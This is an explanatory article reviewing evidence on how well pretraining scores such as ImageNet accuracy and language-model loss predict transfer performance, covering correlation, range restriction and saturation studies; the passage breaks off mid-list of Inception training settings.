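# Benchmark scores as imperfect proxies for model quality: pretraining accuracy and transfer performance

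## What a pretraining score is used for and how transfer is measured

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building most modern machine-learning models. A neural network learns from a broad collection of data, such as a million labelled photographs or several trillion words of text, before anyone adapts it to a particular job. Its pretraining score measures how well it performs the same task on unseen data, such as the share of photographs it labels correctly or how well it predicts text. Developers and researchers often treat this score as a measure of the model's overall quality, assuming that a network with a better score will also do better on the medical scans, car photographs or programming questions people will eventually use it for.

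The pretraining score is then a proxy, a quantity people measure because it is supposed to stand for something else, called the target property. The target property is usually transfer performance, which is how well the model does on a different task after being adapted to it. Researchers call the pretraining task "upstream" and the later tasks "downstream".

### Pretraining and adaptation

The standard case in computer vision starts with ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. Suppose a developer has a network trained on ImageNet and wants it to recognise car models. Stanford Cars, a common test dataset, has 8,144 training photographs in 196 classes, divided by make, model and year. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) points out that ImageNet has more car photographs (12,455) but sorts them into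 only 10 broad classes, such as "sports car". The developer replaces the network's last layer, which has one output per ImageNet class, with a new layer that has 196 outputs, and trains the network on the car photographs. Accuracy on unseen ImageNet photographs is the pretraining score, and accuracy on unseen car photographs is the transfer performance. The two can differ because visual features that separate a sports car from a minivan may not separate two model years of the same saloon.

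In language, the pretraining task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely. They addressed this with post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into a usable one. They first trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with example answers written by hired labellers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next they had labellers rank competing answers and trained a second model to predict those rankings. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the second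 model rated highly.

Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Only the InstructGPT model had been post-trained, so the comparison shows how much post-training can add. It does not show that the quality of the base model stops mattering when both models get the same post-training.

Current models go through more stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter version was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then went through a shorter stage on selected data rich in mathematics and code, and a stage on long documents. Post-training consisted of SFT, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Developers have to choose a base model, or at least a recipe for one, long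 before the last stage produces a result.

### Accuracy and loss

A pretraining score comes in two main forms. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test examples for which the model gives its highest probability to the true label. Cross-entropy loss looks at the probability itself. For N examples, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true label of each, the loss is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p

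A lower loss is better. A model that always gives the true label a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. A single confident mistake raises the loss sharply, since giving the true label a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum. Pretraining loss is this loss measured on held-out pretraining data, which is kept back from training.

The two forms can rank the same models differently. Take two models and three test photographs:

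| Model | Probability given to the true label | Top-1 accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 100% | 0.51 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.45 | 67% | 0.30 |

On the third photograph, model B assigns the remaining 0.55 to a wrong label and so misclassifies it. Model A therefore has higher accuracy, but model B has lower loss because it assigns much higher probability than model A does to the two labels it gets right.

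Vision researchers mostly report accuracy. Language researchers usually report loss, because many next words can be reasonable but only one counts as correct. Two models may split the same text into different tokens, which makes their losses per token hard to compare, so researchers often convert loss to bits per byte. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) defines this as the total cross-entropy over all the held-out tokens, divided by the length of the text in bytes and by log 2. Ettinger and colleagues apply the same unit to downstream tasks by measuring how many bits per byte a model needs for the correct answer to a test question. A figure in bits per byte can therefore describe either the pretraining task or a downstream one, and readers have to check which text it refers to.

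### Three ways to test transfer

Kornblith and colleagues tested each of their networks in three ways, and the differences between them matter for everything that follows.

In fixed-feature transfer, the tester freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on the output of its last hidden layer. The network cannot adjust to the new task, so the result depends on what its weights already encode in a form the classifier can use. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses the method for this reason. It compares five versions of the same 34-layer network on 19 datasets, training one new linear layer each time, so any difference must come from the pretrained weights. If the networks also differ in architecture, the test measures the weights and architecture together.

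Fine-tuning trains all the weights further on the new task, so it measures how useful the pretrained weights are as a starting point. Features that start out poor for the new task can improve, so a network that performed poorly with its weights frozen may catch up.

The third test trains the same architecture from scratch on the new task, so only the design carries over. On Stanford Cars, the best network Kornblith and colleagues tested, Inception v4, reached 93.3% accuracy after fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch. ImageNet pretraining added little to the final accuracy there, although it got the network to that level in about a tenth of the training steps. Without the run from scratch, a reader would probably have credited the 93.3% to what the network had learned from ImageNet.

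Fine-tuning usually gives higher scores than frozen features. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026), the averages over ten datasets are 81.0% with fine-tuning and 77.2% with frozen features. The choice of method can also change how models rank, so a claim that one model transfers better than another should name the method. In *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) tested both methods on 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. A network trained on all the ImageNet labels scored 65.6% with fine-tuning and 57.3% with frozen features. A network taken from an image generator beat two networks pretrained on puzzles made from image patches when all three were frozen, but scored well below both after fine-tuning.

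Language models allow a simpler test that requires no further training. The tester gives the base model a question and compares the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. This is convenient during development, but because the test comes before post-training, it may not predict how the model will perform afterward.

### Three decisions that rest on one score

Developers use a pretraining score to choose an architecture, to choose training settings (including the data), and to decide which checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from some point in training) to keep. A score that is a good guide to one of these choices may be a poor guide to another.

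*The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, reports that loss correlates well with downstream performance for many architecture choices and can be a sufficient measure for them. Loss can mislead when comparing training data. Training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on general web pages because the next token in Wikipedia is easier to predict, but the resulting model is not necessarily more capable. Measuring every candidate's loss on the same held-out text avoids comparing losses on texts of different difficulty, though it still favours whichever training data most resembles that text.

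*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies how to train when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. It selected training settings by validation loss (loss on held-out data) and ran downstream benchmarks only after the selection was finished. Results on the three benchmarks, all of science or common-sense questions, showed trends similar to the loss. This is decent evidence for using validation loss as a proxy for downstream performance, because the benchmarks had no influence on the selection, but it covers only small models and fairly easy questions.

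Developers of models that read molecules as text commonly use pretraining loss alone to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to pick. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) warns that this practice may not bring consistent gains downstream. Pretraining scores may therefore be unreliable even for selecting checkpoints, which seems like their safest use because the candidates share an architecture, a dataset and a training run.

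Some projects now let software make several of these decisions. In AutoResearch, a test by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, an AI agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model and keeps each change that lowers validation bits per byte. The agent can change the architecture, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) compares AI systems over 123 such experiments on this measure alone. One would expect such intense selection to run into Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its link with the target once people use it to choose.

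### Correlation, slope and log-odds

To check a proxy, researchers plot pretraining score against transfer performance for a group of models and summarise the plot in a few numbers. The Pearson correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The Spearman rank correlation, ρ, uses only the order of the models, so it is 1 whenever the two rankings match, whatever the shape of the curve. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 language models by their loss on general web text and compared the result with the models' accuracy on six hard reasoning benchmarks. The mean ρ was 0.36. Roughly, a correlation of that size means that ranking by loss gives the right order for about six pairs of models in ten, compared with five by chance. These models had already been through post-training,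 which makes this a harsher test than a comparison of base models would be.

A developer deciding whether a gain in ImageNet accuracy is worth pursuing needs to know the slope of its relationship with transfer accuracy, not just the correlation. Suppose the ImageNet accuracy of ten networks rises from 70% to 80% while their accuracy on bird photographs rises linearly from 60.0% to 60.5%. The correlation is 1, but each extra point on ImageNet comes with only a twentieth of a point on birds. The range of ImageNet accuracies also matters. Kornblith and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy tracked transfer closely across networks that scored from 71.6% to 80.8% on ImageNet. A strong trend over nine points can still give many wrong predictions about which of two networks 0.3 points apart will transfer better.

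Raw percentages make poor axes for such plots. A rise from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, and a rise from 98% to 99% removes half of all the errors. Kornblith and colleagues therefore convert each accuracy p to log-odds:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

On the log-odds scale, an accuracy gain from 50% to 51% is an increase of 0.04, and one from 98% to 99% is an increase of 0.70, more than seventeen times as much. An increase of Δ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^Δ, whatever the starting point. The scale also makes it more reasonable to average over datasets of unequal difficulty, because a plain average of accuracies would hide improvements on the easy ones.

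### Why developers use the proxy

The first obstacle to measuring transfer directly is the amount of computation it takes. To choose fine-tuning settings, Kornblith and colleagues tried 56 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each of 16 networks on each of 12 datasets, a total of 10,752 training runs. Zhai and colleagues tried only four combinations per task and could test one mid-sized network on all 19 tasks in three hours on a single graphics processor, but those hours add up when a team tests every variant it tries. Language models require more computation. Hugging Face ran more than 100 trial runs while developing SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, and trials and debugging together took 161,280 GPU-hours, over half as much as the main pretraining run. Putting each candidate through post-training would add far more. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, post-training took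 about nine days, partly because Ettinger and colleagues had to search again for settings that suited the base model. Measuring the loss takes almost no extra computation, and developers can use the same held-out text for every candidate.

The second obstacle is that small models, and large ones early in training, often score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so developers cannot use the benchmark to tell a good candidate from a bad one while there is still time to change plans. Loss falls smoothly from the start, but Patel and colleagues point out that generic loss isn't specific to the task, while direct tests are specific but expensive and often uninformative early on.

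Downstream scores are also noisy. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models. A one-point difference between two training recipes on such a test may therefore be noise. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also reports noisy scores on individual tasks, especially for small models, and gets smoother trends by measuring bits per byte on the downstream answers instead of accuracy.

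Sometimes the proxy tracks downstream performance closely. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots downstream results against validation loss for models of several sizes, trained with several ways of stretching a limited supply of text, and all the runs fall on a single curve. Those runs came from one project, whereas the 18 models that Patel and colleagues ranked came from six families and had gone through six kinds of post-training. This variety probably explains much of the difference between the single curve and their correlation of 0.36.

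## Comparisons across many vision models

Researchers have most often studied how pretraining scores relate to transfer performance by comparing many image classifiers, using ImageNet accuracy as the score. The first large comparison found an almost perfect correlation. Later comparisons, which used other models and tasks, found correlations ranging from strongly positive to negative.

### Sixteen networks and one training recipe

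Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 convolutional networks (networks that pass small learned filters over an image), from a MobileNet with 2.2 million parameters to a NASNet with 84.7 million. They retrained all 16 on ImageNet with the same settings and adapted each one to 12 datasets of food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures, scenes and everyday objects, each with 2,040 to 75,750 training photographs. For each network, they averaged the log-odds of a correct answer over the 12 datasets. They then correlated these averages with the networks' log-odds on ImageNet.

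| Test | Pearson r | Spearman ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Training from scratch | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Fixed features, public checkpoints | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The first two rows show that choosing the network with the best ImageNet accuracy was a sound policy for a developer in 2018. Fine-tuning a better network also gave results as good as those of methods designed specially for transfer. Shared images are unlikely to explain the correlation, since no more than 2.3% of the test images in any of the 12 datasets also appeared in ImageNet's training set.

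The correlation of 0.96 is for scores averaged over 12 datasets, and the correlations for single datasets vary a good deal. Kornblith and colleagues published every network's score on every dataset. The scores after fine-tuning give a correlation of 0.97 on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of everyday objects, but only about 0.5 on Stanford Cars. NASNet-A Large had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the 16 networks, at 80.8%, but its 91.1% on Stanford Cars was slightly below the 91.4% of MobileNet v1, which had 72.4% on ImageNet.

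When the networks were trained from scratch, the correlation depended on the amount of data. It was 0.86 on the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images and 0.29 on the seven smaller ones, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. Kornblith and colleagues suggest that ImageNet accuracy reflects both how much an architecture can learn and how well its built-in assumptions suit photographs. With little data, the assumptions may matter more, so a network that excels on a million photographs has less of an advantage.

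Pretraining also helped far more on some datasets than on others. On Caltech-101, another collection of everyday objects, Inception v4 reached 94.9% after fine-tuning and 75.4% from scratch. On FGVC Aircraft, where the task is to tell aircraft models apart, it reached 89.0% and 88.8%, an even smaller gap than the 0.6 points on Stanford Cars. Training from scratch matched fine-tuning on the aircraft with as few as 16 training images per class. ImageNet has labels for many breeds of dog but few kinds of car, which may be why the learned features added so little. When a network with higher ImageNet accuracy does better on cars or aircraft, the improvement probably comes mostly from its architecture.

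The last row of the table shows what happened when Kornblith and colleagues froze public checkpoints of the same architectures. The correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.37 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16), because the original developers had used different regularisation, the techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Most people who need a pretrained network download one, so for frozen features the 0.37 is closer to their situation than the 0.99.

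### Other training objectives and other architectures

All 16 of those networks had learned from ImageNet's labels. A self-supervised network learns from images without labels, for example by treating every photograph as its own class and learning to recognise distorted copies of it. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) compared 13 such networks on 40 downstream tasks. All 13 were 50-layer ResNets, so architecture could not account for the differences in their results. Their ImageNet accuracy came from a simple classifier fitted to the frozen features after pretraining, so it is strictly a transfer result rather than a pretraining score.

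ImageNet accuracy closely tracked performance on datasets similar to those Kornblith and colleagues used, when labelled examples were plentiful. The link was weaker for few-shot recognition (learning a class from a handful of examples) on unfamiliar kinds of image, for locating objects, and for tasks that require a prediction for every pixel. It disappeared on photographs of skin lesions. In semantic segmentation, which assigns each pixel to a category, PCL-v1 ranked first of the 13 methods with an ImageNet accuracy of only 61.5%, while DeepCluster-v2 ranked near the bottom with 75.2%.

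Ericsson and colleagues also included an ordinary supervised network, trained on ImageNet's labels. It had the highest ImageNet accuracy, 77.2%, but with frozen features it averaged 73.8% on the 11 standard recognition datasets, against 78.9% for DeepCluster-v2. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (2023) reports that ImageNet accuracy predicted few-shot accuracy well among 32 self-supervised networks but not among supervised ones. The best self-supervised network scored only 77% on ImageNet but beat every supervised one on the few-shot tasks. Goodhart's law would suggest results like these, since the supervised networks were trained directly on the labels that the ImageNet test uses.

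Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, studied the effect of architecture alone. They drew 500 convolutional architectures at random from one large family and trained each from scratch on ImageNet and on eight other datasets. Architectures that did well on ImageNet also tended to do well on museum photographs of 291 insect species, and to a lesser degree on coral reefs and skin lesions. On two datasets, one of power lines and one of natural scenes, the correlation was strongly negative, and some of the best ImageNet architectures did very badly.

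The number of classes was part of the reason. Tuggener and colleagues made smaller versions of ImageNet by randomly choosing 100, 10, 5 or 2 of its classes. Errors on the full dataset correlated very closely with errors on the 100-class version but were practically unrelated to errors on the two-class version, even though the photographs came from the same source. Comparing each dataset with an ImageNet version that had a similar number of classes raised the average correlation 2.5-fold.

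Those results apply to choosing an architecture that one will then train from scratch. The 500 networks were also small, with nearly equal computing costs, so the comparison leaves out the gains that come from simply using a bigger network. When Tuggener and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks instead, they found higher correlations, according to the summary of their work by Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*

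### Saturation over thousands of training runs

A straight line fitted to 16 networks between 71.6% and 80.8% is weak evidence about what happens outside that range. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) studied a far wider range, using results from more than 4,800 training runs that researchers had carried out for other purposes. The networks had ten million to ten billion parameters, and about 3,000 were Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. The upstream task was classification on either ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million images in 21,000 classes, or JFT, a Google dataset of 303 million images in 18,000 classes. For the downstream tasks, they mostly used fixed-feature transfer with at most 25 images per class.

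As upstream accuracy rose, downstream accuracy rose too, but on most tasks it began to level off well below 100%. Abnar and colleagues describe the relationship with a power law:

e_DS = k · (e_US)^α + e_IR

Here e_DS and e_US are the downstream and upstream errors, each equal to one minus the accuracy. The constant k is how much downstream error would fall if upstream error fell from 100% to zero. The exponent α determines where in that range the gains are largest. When α is above 1, each further point of upstream accuracy improves downstream accuracy less than the one before. The last term, e_IR, is the "irreducible error" that would remain downstream even with a perfect upstream score, so downstream accuracy saturates at 1 − e_IR.

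Suppose k = 0.6, α = 1.5 and e_IR = 0.10. Raising upstream accuracy from 40% to 50% then raises downstream accuracy from 62.1% to 68.8%, a gain of 6.7 points. Going from 80% to 90% upstream adds only 3.5 points, from 84.6% to 88.1%. Downstream accuracy cannot exceed 90%, however high upstream accuracy gets.

Abnar and colleagues prefer to find the three constants by fitting the curve to the upper edge of the convex hull, the tightest outline without dents that one can draw around all the points. A curve fitted to all the runs describes the average run, which depends on how many poor runs people happened to try. The upper edge shows the best downstream accuracy these models can give at each level of upstream accuracy, including when they are combined at random. If one model scores 40% upstream and 60% downstream, and another scores 50% and 70%, choosing between them by coin toss for each image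 gives 45% and 65% on average. Changing the coin's odds gives the other points on the line between them. Curves fitted to the upper edge predicted held-out runs with about a tenth of the error of curves fitted to all the points.

The method is biased because the upper edge of a convex hull cannot bend upward, so it would hide any range in which downstream gains speed up. But the edge can be straight, so the method does not force the curve to flatten. Accuracy levelled off within the range of the data when models classified tissue from colon tumours and land use in aerial photographs. It also levelled off in a separate set of runs in which Abnar and colleagues varied only network size, the amount of data and the length of training.

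The exact saturation values are less reliable. Abnar and colleagues tested the curves' predictions by fitting them to runs with upstream accuracy below 45% and checking them on runs between 45% and 50%. The saturation value is an estimate of downstream accuracy at 100% upstream accuracy, which is far outside the tested range and may be impossible to reach if some of the upstream labels are wrong or ambiguous.

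Abnar and colleagues trace the irreducible error to the features. Photographs that nobody could label with certainty can't alone explain it, because the error changed when the upstream dataset was switched and usually shrank with more labelled examples per class, and neither change makes the downstream photographs any clearer. On the colon tissue images, a classifier did better on features from the fifth or sixth layer than on those from the last layer before the output, so the top of the network had become specialised in ways that did not help.

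In the separate runs, larger networks, more data and longer training all moved results along the same curve, so these three factors added little to predictions of transfer performance once upstream accuracy was known. This supports using the upstream score to track a model as it grows. However, differences in architecture and training settings scattered the runs widely below the upper edge, and some changes to the final layer improved transfer while lowering upstream accuracy. Among models with similar upstream accuracy, the best model for one task could perform much worse on another task than the best model for that task.

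Abnar and colleagues suspect that Kornblith and colleagues found a straight-line relationship because their networks covered too small a range of accuracies. That may well be right, although the two projects also differ in upstream dataset, architecture and number of labelled examples. In the separate runs that varied only network size, data and training length, the relationship was close to a straight line when ImageNet was the downstream task. How soon performance on a task levels off seems to depend on how much the task resembles the pretraining task.

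### Six practical datasets

Kornblith and colleagues used 12 datasets, each collected mostly from the web, as ImageNet was. Fang and colleagues chose six datasets that specialists had put together for a practical purpose, such as screening for eye disease. On each dataset, they fine-tuned 19 networks pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012; 56.5% accuracy on ImageNet) to EfficientNet B4 (2019; 83.4%), and searched widely for the best fine-tuning settings each time.

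Over the whole range, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on the downstream measures. Most of that trend came from the five weakest networks, and little of it remained among the 14 that scored above 70% on ImageNet. The slopes in the table use a scale of 0 to 100 for every downstream measure.

| Dataset | Task | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | Name the animal in a picture from an automatic camera | 0.17 | 0.11 |
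| APTOS 2019 Blindness | Grade diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Human Protein Atlas | Identify proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Tell malignant skin lesions from harmless ones | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diagnose a crop disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| EuroSAT | Classify land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

On four of the six tasks, a ten-point increase in ImageNet accuracy was associated with a gain of half a point or less in downstream accuracy. VGG-16, a 2014 design, scored 73.4% on ImageNet and 75.9% on the camera-trap pictures. EfficientNet B4 scored ten points higher than VGG-16 on ImageNet but reached 73.5% on the camera-trap pictures.

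If transfer accuracy does not rise with ImageNet accuracy, the features may not transfer, or the models may already score near the maximum on the new task. The second explanation seems to fit EuroSAT, where every network above 70% on ImageNet scored between 98.7% and 99.3%. With 5,400 test images, chance alone moves a score of 99% by about 0.13 points in either direction, so a correlation of 0.05 among such scores is almost no evidence about transfer.

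On blindness detection, by contrast, the networks stopped improving with ImageNet accuracy while there was still plenty of room to improve. The evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Scores there use a weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the clinicians' grades and penalises large disagreements most; 1 is perfect agreement. Fang and colleagues submitted improved versions of their networks, with larger images, more training data and more augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as shifts in colour or rotations). The 50-layer ResNet scored 0.896, and the 152-layer one, which is better on ImageNet, scored 0.890. Inception-ResNet v2 also scored 0.896. With further changes to the training, the winning team's Inception-ResNet v2 scored 0.927 by itself, and the team's full entry, which combined it with other networks, scored 0.936.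 Additional augmentation alone raised the score by about 0.03.

On melanoma, Fang and colleagues found a clearer trend when they scored the networks by accuracy than by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably a network ranks malignant lesions above harmless ones. The area under the curve is the better measure for this task because fewer than one lesion in ten was malignant, so a network could get high accuracy by calling nearly everything harmless.

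Fang and colleagues used ready-made checkpoints with a mixture of training recipes, but the recipes probably don't explain why their results differed so much from the earlier ones. When they fine-tuned their networks on CIFAR-10, one of the web datasets from the earlier comparison, the strong correlation returned. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the small number of classes in the practical datasets is also an unlikely explanation. Training set size is unlikely to be the reason either, because the practical datasets' training sets were about as large as the earlier ones.

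The remaining possible explanation is the images themselves. Fang and colleagues measured how far each dataset is from ImageNet using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections inside a standard network. The six practical datasets had distances between 152 and 231, while 11 of the 12 web datasets were below 144. The exception was FGVC Aircraft, at 183. Stanford Cars was the next farthest web dataset, and these were the two on which pretraining helped Inception v4 so little. But the distance is a rough guide at best, because the microscope images of proteins were the farthest of all, at 231, and had the steepest slope of the six practical datasets.

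Some networks do consistently better on practical images than their ImageNet accuracy would predict. For each of six datasets, Fang and colleagues tried to predict the networks' scores from their average on the other five. This average added information beyond ImageNet accuracy on every dataset except EuroSAT, while ImageNet accuracy added information beyond the average on only two.

### How much a narrow range can explain

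Leaving out the weakest networks lowers the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer performance even when the relationship stays the same, an effect called range restriction. The remaining networks have more similar ImageNet scores, but the scatter around the line is as large as before, so the trend accounts for less of the variation.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let r be the correlation among all the models, and measure downstream performance in units that make its variance 1. The straight line then accounts for r² of the variance, and the scatter around it accounts for 1 − r². Now keep only models within a narrower range of ImageNet accuracy, and let u be the ratio of their standard deviation to the original one. The part due to the line shrinks to r²u², and the scatter stays at 1 − r². The new correlation is

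r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of r = 0.96 falls to r' = 0.65 when the spread in ImageNet accuracy is a quarter of the original (u = 0.25), and to 0.32 when it is a tenth (u = 0.1). In the comparison by Kornblith and colleagues, the standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy was 2.9 points, so u = 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The top models on a leaderboard can easily be that close together. The correlation among them would be weak even if the relationship that held for the whole group were unchanged.

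Unlike the correlation, the slope stays the same when the range of ImageNet accuracy narrows. The slope equals the correlation times the standard deviation of downstream performance, divided by that of ImageNet accuracy. In the narrower group, the ImageNet standard deviation becomes u times its old value, and the downstream standard deviation becomes √(1 − r² + r²u²) times its old value. These changes exactly cancel the change in the correlation, provided the relationship is a straight line with even scatter and the models are selected only by ImageNet accuracy. Having fewer models over a narrower range makes the estimate of the slope less precise, so it may be too low or too high by chance, but range restriction doesn't bias it toward zero. Arguing that downstream performance has levelled off therefore requires evidence about the slope or the shape of the curve, not just a drop in correlation.

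The camera-trap results make a good test because Fang and colleagues list every network's score. Across all 19 networks, the correlation is 0.79 and the slope is 0.39. The 14 networks above 70% have 48% of the original spread, so range restriction alone should lower the correlation to about 0.52. It actually falls to 0.17, and the slope falls to 0.11. This suggests levelling off, but the camera-trap results alone don't settle the question, because with only 14 networks the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −0.3 to 0.5, which includes the original 0.39.

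The result for blindness detection is more certain. The slope above 70% ImageNet accuracy is 0.01, and its 95% interval extends only to about 0.09. Even at the top of that interval, ten more points of ImageNet accuracy would correspond to a gain of about 0.009 in kappa, less than a third of the gain from augmentation in the Kaggle test.

A narrow range of ImageNet scores also can't explain why the practical datasets gave weaker correlations than the web ones. The 14 networks in the table of slopes had a standard deviation of 3.9 points on ImageNet, compared with 2.9 points for the earlier 16 networks.

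### Current vision encoders

Since those comparisons, many developers have moved from ImageNet classifiers to general-purpose vision encoders, networks that turn an image into features for another system to use. Some learn from images paired with captions (CLIP and SigLIP 2, for example), and others from images alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3). As with the earlier self-supervised models, developers measure these encoders' ImageNet accuracy after pretraining them on a different task, but people still use it as a sign of general quality.

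In *BioBench*, Stevens (2025) tested how well ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on ecology tasks. He froze 46 checkpoints from 11 model families and fitted simple classifiers for nine tasks, including naming plankton, fungi and pressed plants, recognising individual beluga whales, and labelling animal behaviour in drone video. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variance in the average score. The rank correlation was 0.55 across all checkpoints and 0.42 among those above 75% on ImageNet.

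Stevens uses the formula ½(1 − ρ) to convert the 0.42 into a 30% chance that, of two models, the one with the better ImageNet score is the worse model. That formula is exact for Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on counting pairs, but he had calculated Spearman's ρ. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a Spearman correlation of 0.42 means that about 36% of pairs are in the wrong order, rather than 30%.

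His claim that the mismatch grows among the best models is less well supported. By the range-restriction formula, narrowing the spread of ImageNet accuracy to about 70% of its original size would be enough to lower the correlation from 0.55 to 0.42. Accuracy in the full set runs from 34% or lower up to 89%, so keeping only the checkpoints above 75% very likely narrows the spread more than that. The confidence interval for the 0.42, from 0.15 to 0.65, also includes 0.55. The results do establish that the correlation is modest even across the full set.

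SigLIP 2 had both the highest ImageNet accuracy (88.9%) and the highest ecology average (43.5), so a developer choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have picked the best model overall for ecology. ImageNet accuracy was less useful for ranking the other models. The best DINOv2 and AIMv2 checkpoints both scored 86.7% on ImageNet, but averaged 41.7 and 36.9 on ecology. BioCLIP 2, a model specialised in living things, matched DINOv2's average with only 80.0% on ImageNet. V-JEPA, a video model with 49.0% on ImageNet, was the best in the table of leading checkpoints at telling individual whales apart, though all of them were far behind a system built for that task. These tests used frozen features, so fine-tuning might change the order.

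Papers from 2026 tend to report ImageNet accuracy alongside other measures or leave it out. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) tests frozen encoders on ImageNet, on tasks that require a prediction for every pixel or point, such as depth estimation, and on answering questions about images when paired with a language model. *RADIO1D* (2026) gives a reason for testing this broadly. DINOv3 is excellent at segmentation but relatively poor at reading text in images, whereas developers use SigLIP 2 widely in vision-language systems and rarely for segmentation. Even on ImageNet, the comparison between the two depends on which features are used. Both networks produce separate features for each patch of the image. DINOv3's patch features classify ImageNet photographs better on average, but the features at three of SigLIP 2's positions summarize the whole image unusually well.

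*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders by connecting each to a language model and averaging the results of 11 tests. Versions of SigLIP 2 take the top nine places. One encoder ranks second with one language model and fifth with another, so even this more direct test does not give an encoder a fixed rank. The effect of image resolution also depends on the task. Raising it from 256 to 384 pixels increased one SigLIP 2 version's score on questions about documents from 15.9 to 24.6, but lowered its score on describing everyday photographs from 85.9 to 77.9. Accuracy at naming the main object in a photograph could hardly have predicted both changes.

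ImageNet accuracy still separates weak encoders from strong ones. Among strong encoders, it poorly predicts which will do best on a particular task, at least in ecology, where the correlation has been measured directly.

### Causes that a comparison cannot separate

ConvNeXt-tiny reached 78.5% on the camera traps, while EfficientNet B4, which is slightly better on ImageNet, reached 73.5%. The two networks differ in design, size and pretraining augmentation, and any of these differences, or a combination, could explain the gap. Comparing more networks wouldn't help much to identify the cause, because newer architectures usually come with newer training recipes.

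Fang and colleagues held the architecture fixed, comparing three versions of a 50-layer ResNet that differed in their pretraining augmentation and were fine-tuned in the same way. The augmentation method AugMix raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 77.5%, but accuracy on the camera traps fell from 72.0% to 71.6%. Another method, RandAugment, raised ImageNet accuracy to 78.8% and camera-trap accuracy to 72.9%. The downstream differences are small, but both methods would count as improvements if judged by ImageNet accuracy alone.

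The public checkpoints that Kornblith and colleagues tested are a larger case of the same problem. Different training settings lowered the correlation from 0.99 to 0.37, even though the architectures were the same. Much of the transfer advantage of ResNets and DenseNets came from how people had trained them, but a plot of the public checkpoints alone would have suggested that their architectures were better for transfer. Finding out which setting was responsible requires retraining the same network several times and changing one setting at a time.

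## Controlled experiments on vision models: better accuracy, less useful features

Researchers have retrained the same networks with and without several techniques that developers adopted because they raise ImageNet accuracy. Many of these techniques make a network's frozen features less useful for other tasks.

### Four settings in the Inception recipe

Kornblith and colleagues ran one such test to find out why their correlation of 0.99 fell so far when they switched to public checkpoints. They identified four choices in the training recipe for the Inception networks, which the developers of several other networks had copied:

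- *Label smoothing* takes a small share of the target probability, typically 0.1, away from the true label and divides it equally among all the classes.
- *Dropout* sets a random selection of the last hidden layer's outputs to zero at each training step.
- An *auxiliary head* is a second classifier that developers attach partway through the network during training and discard afterwards.
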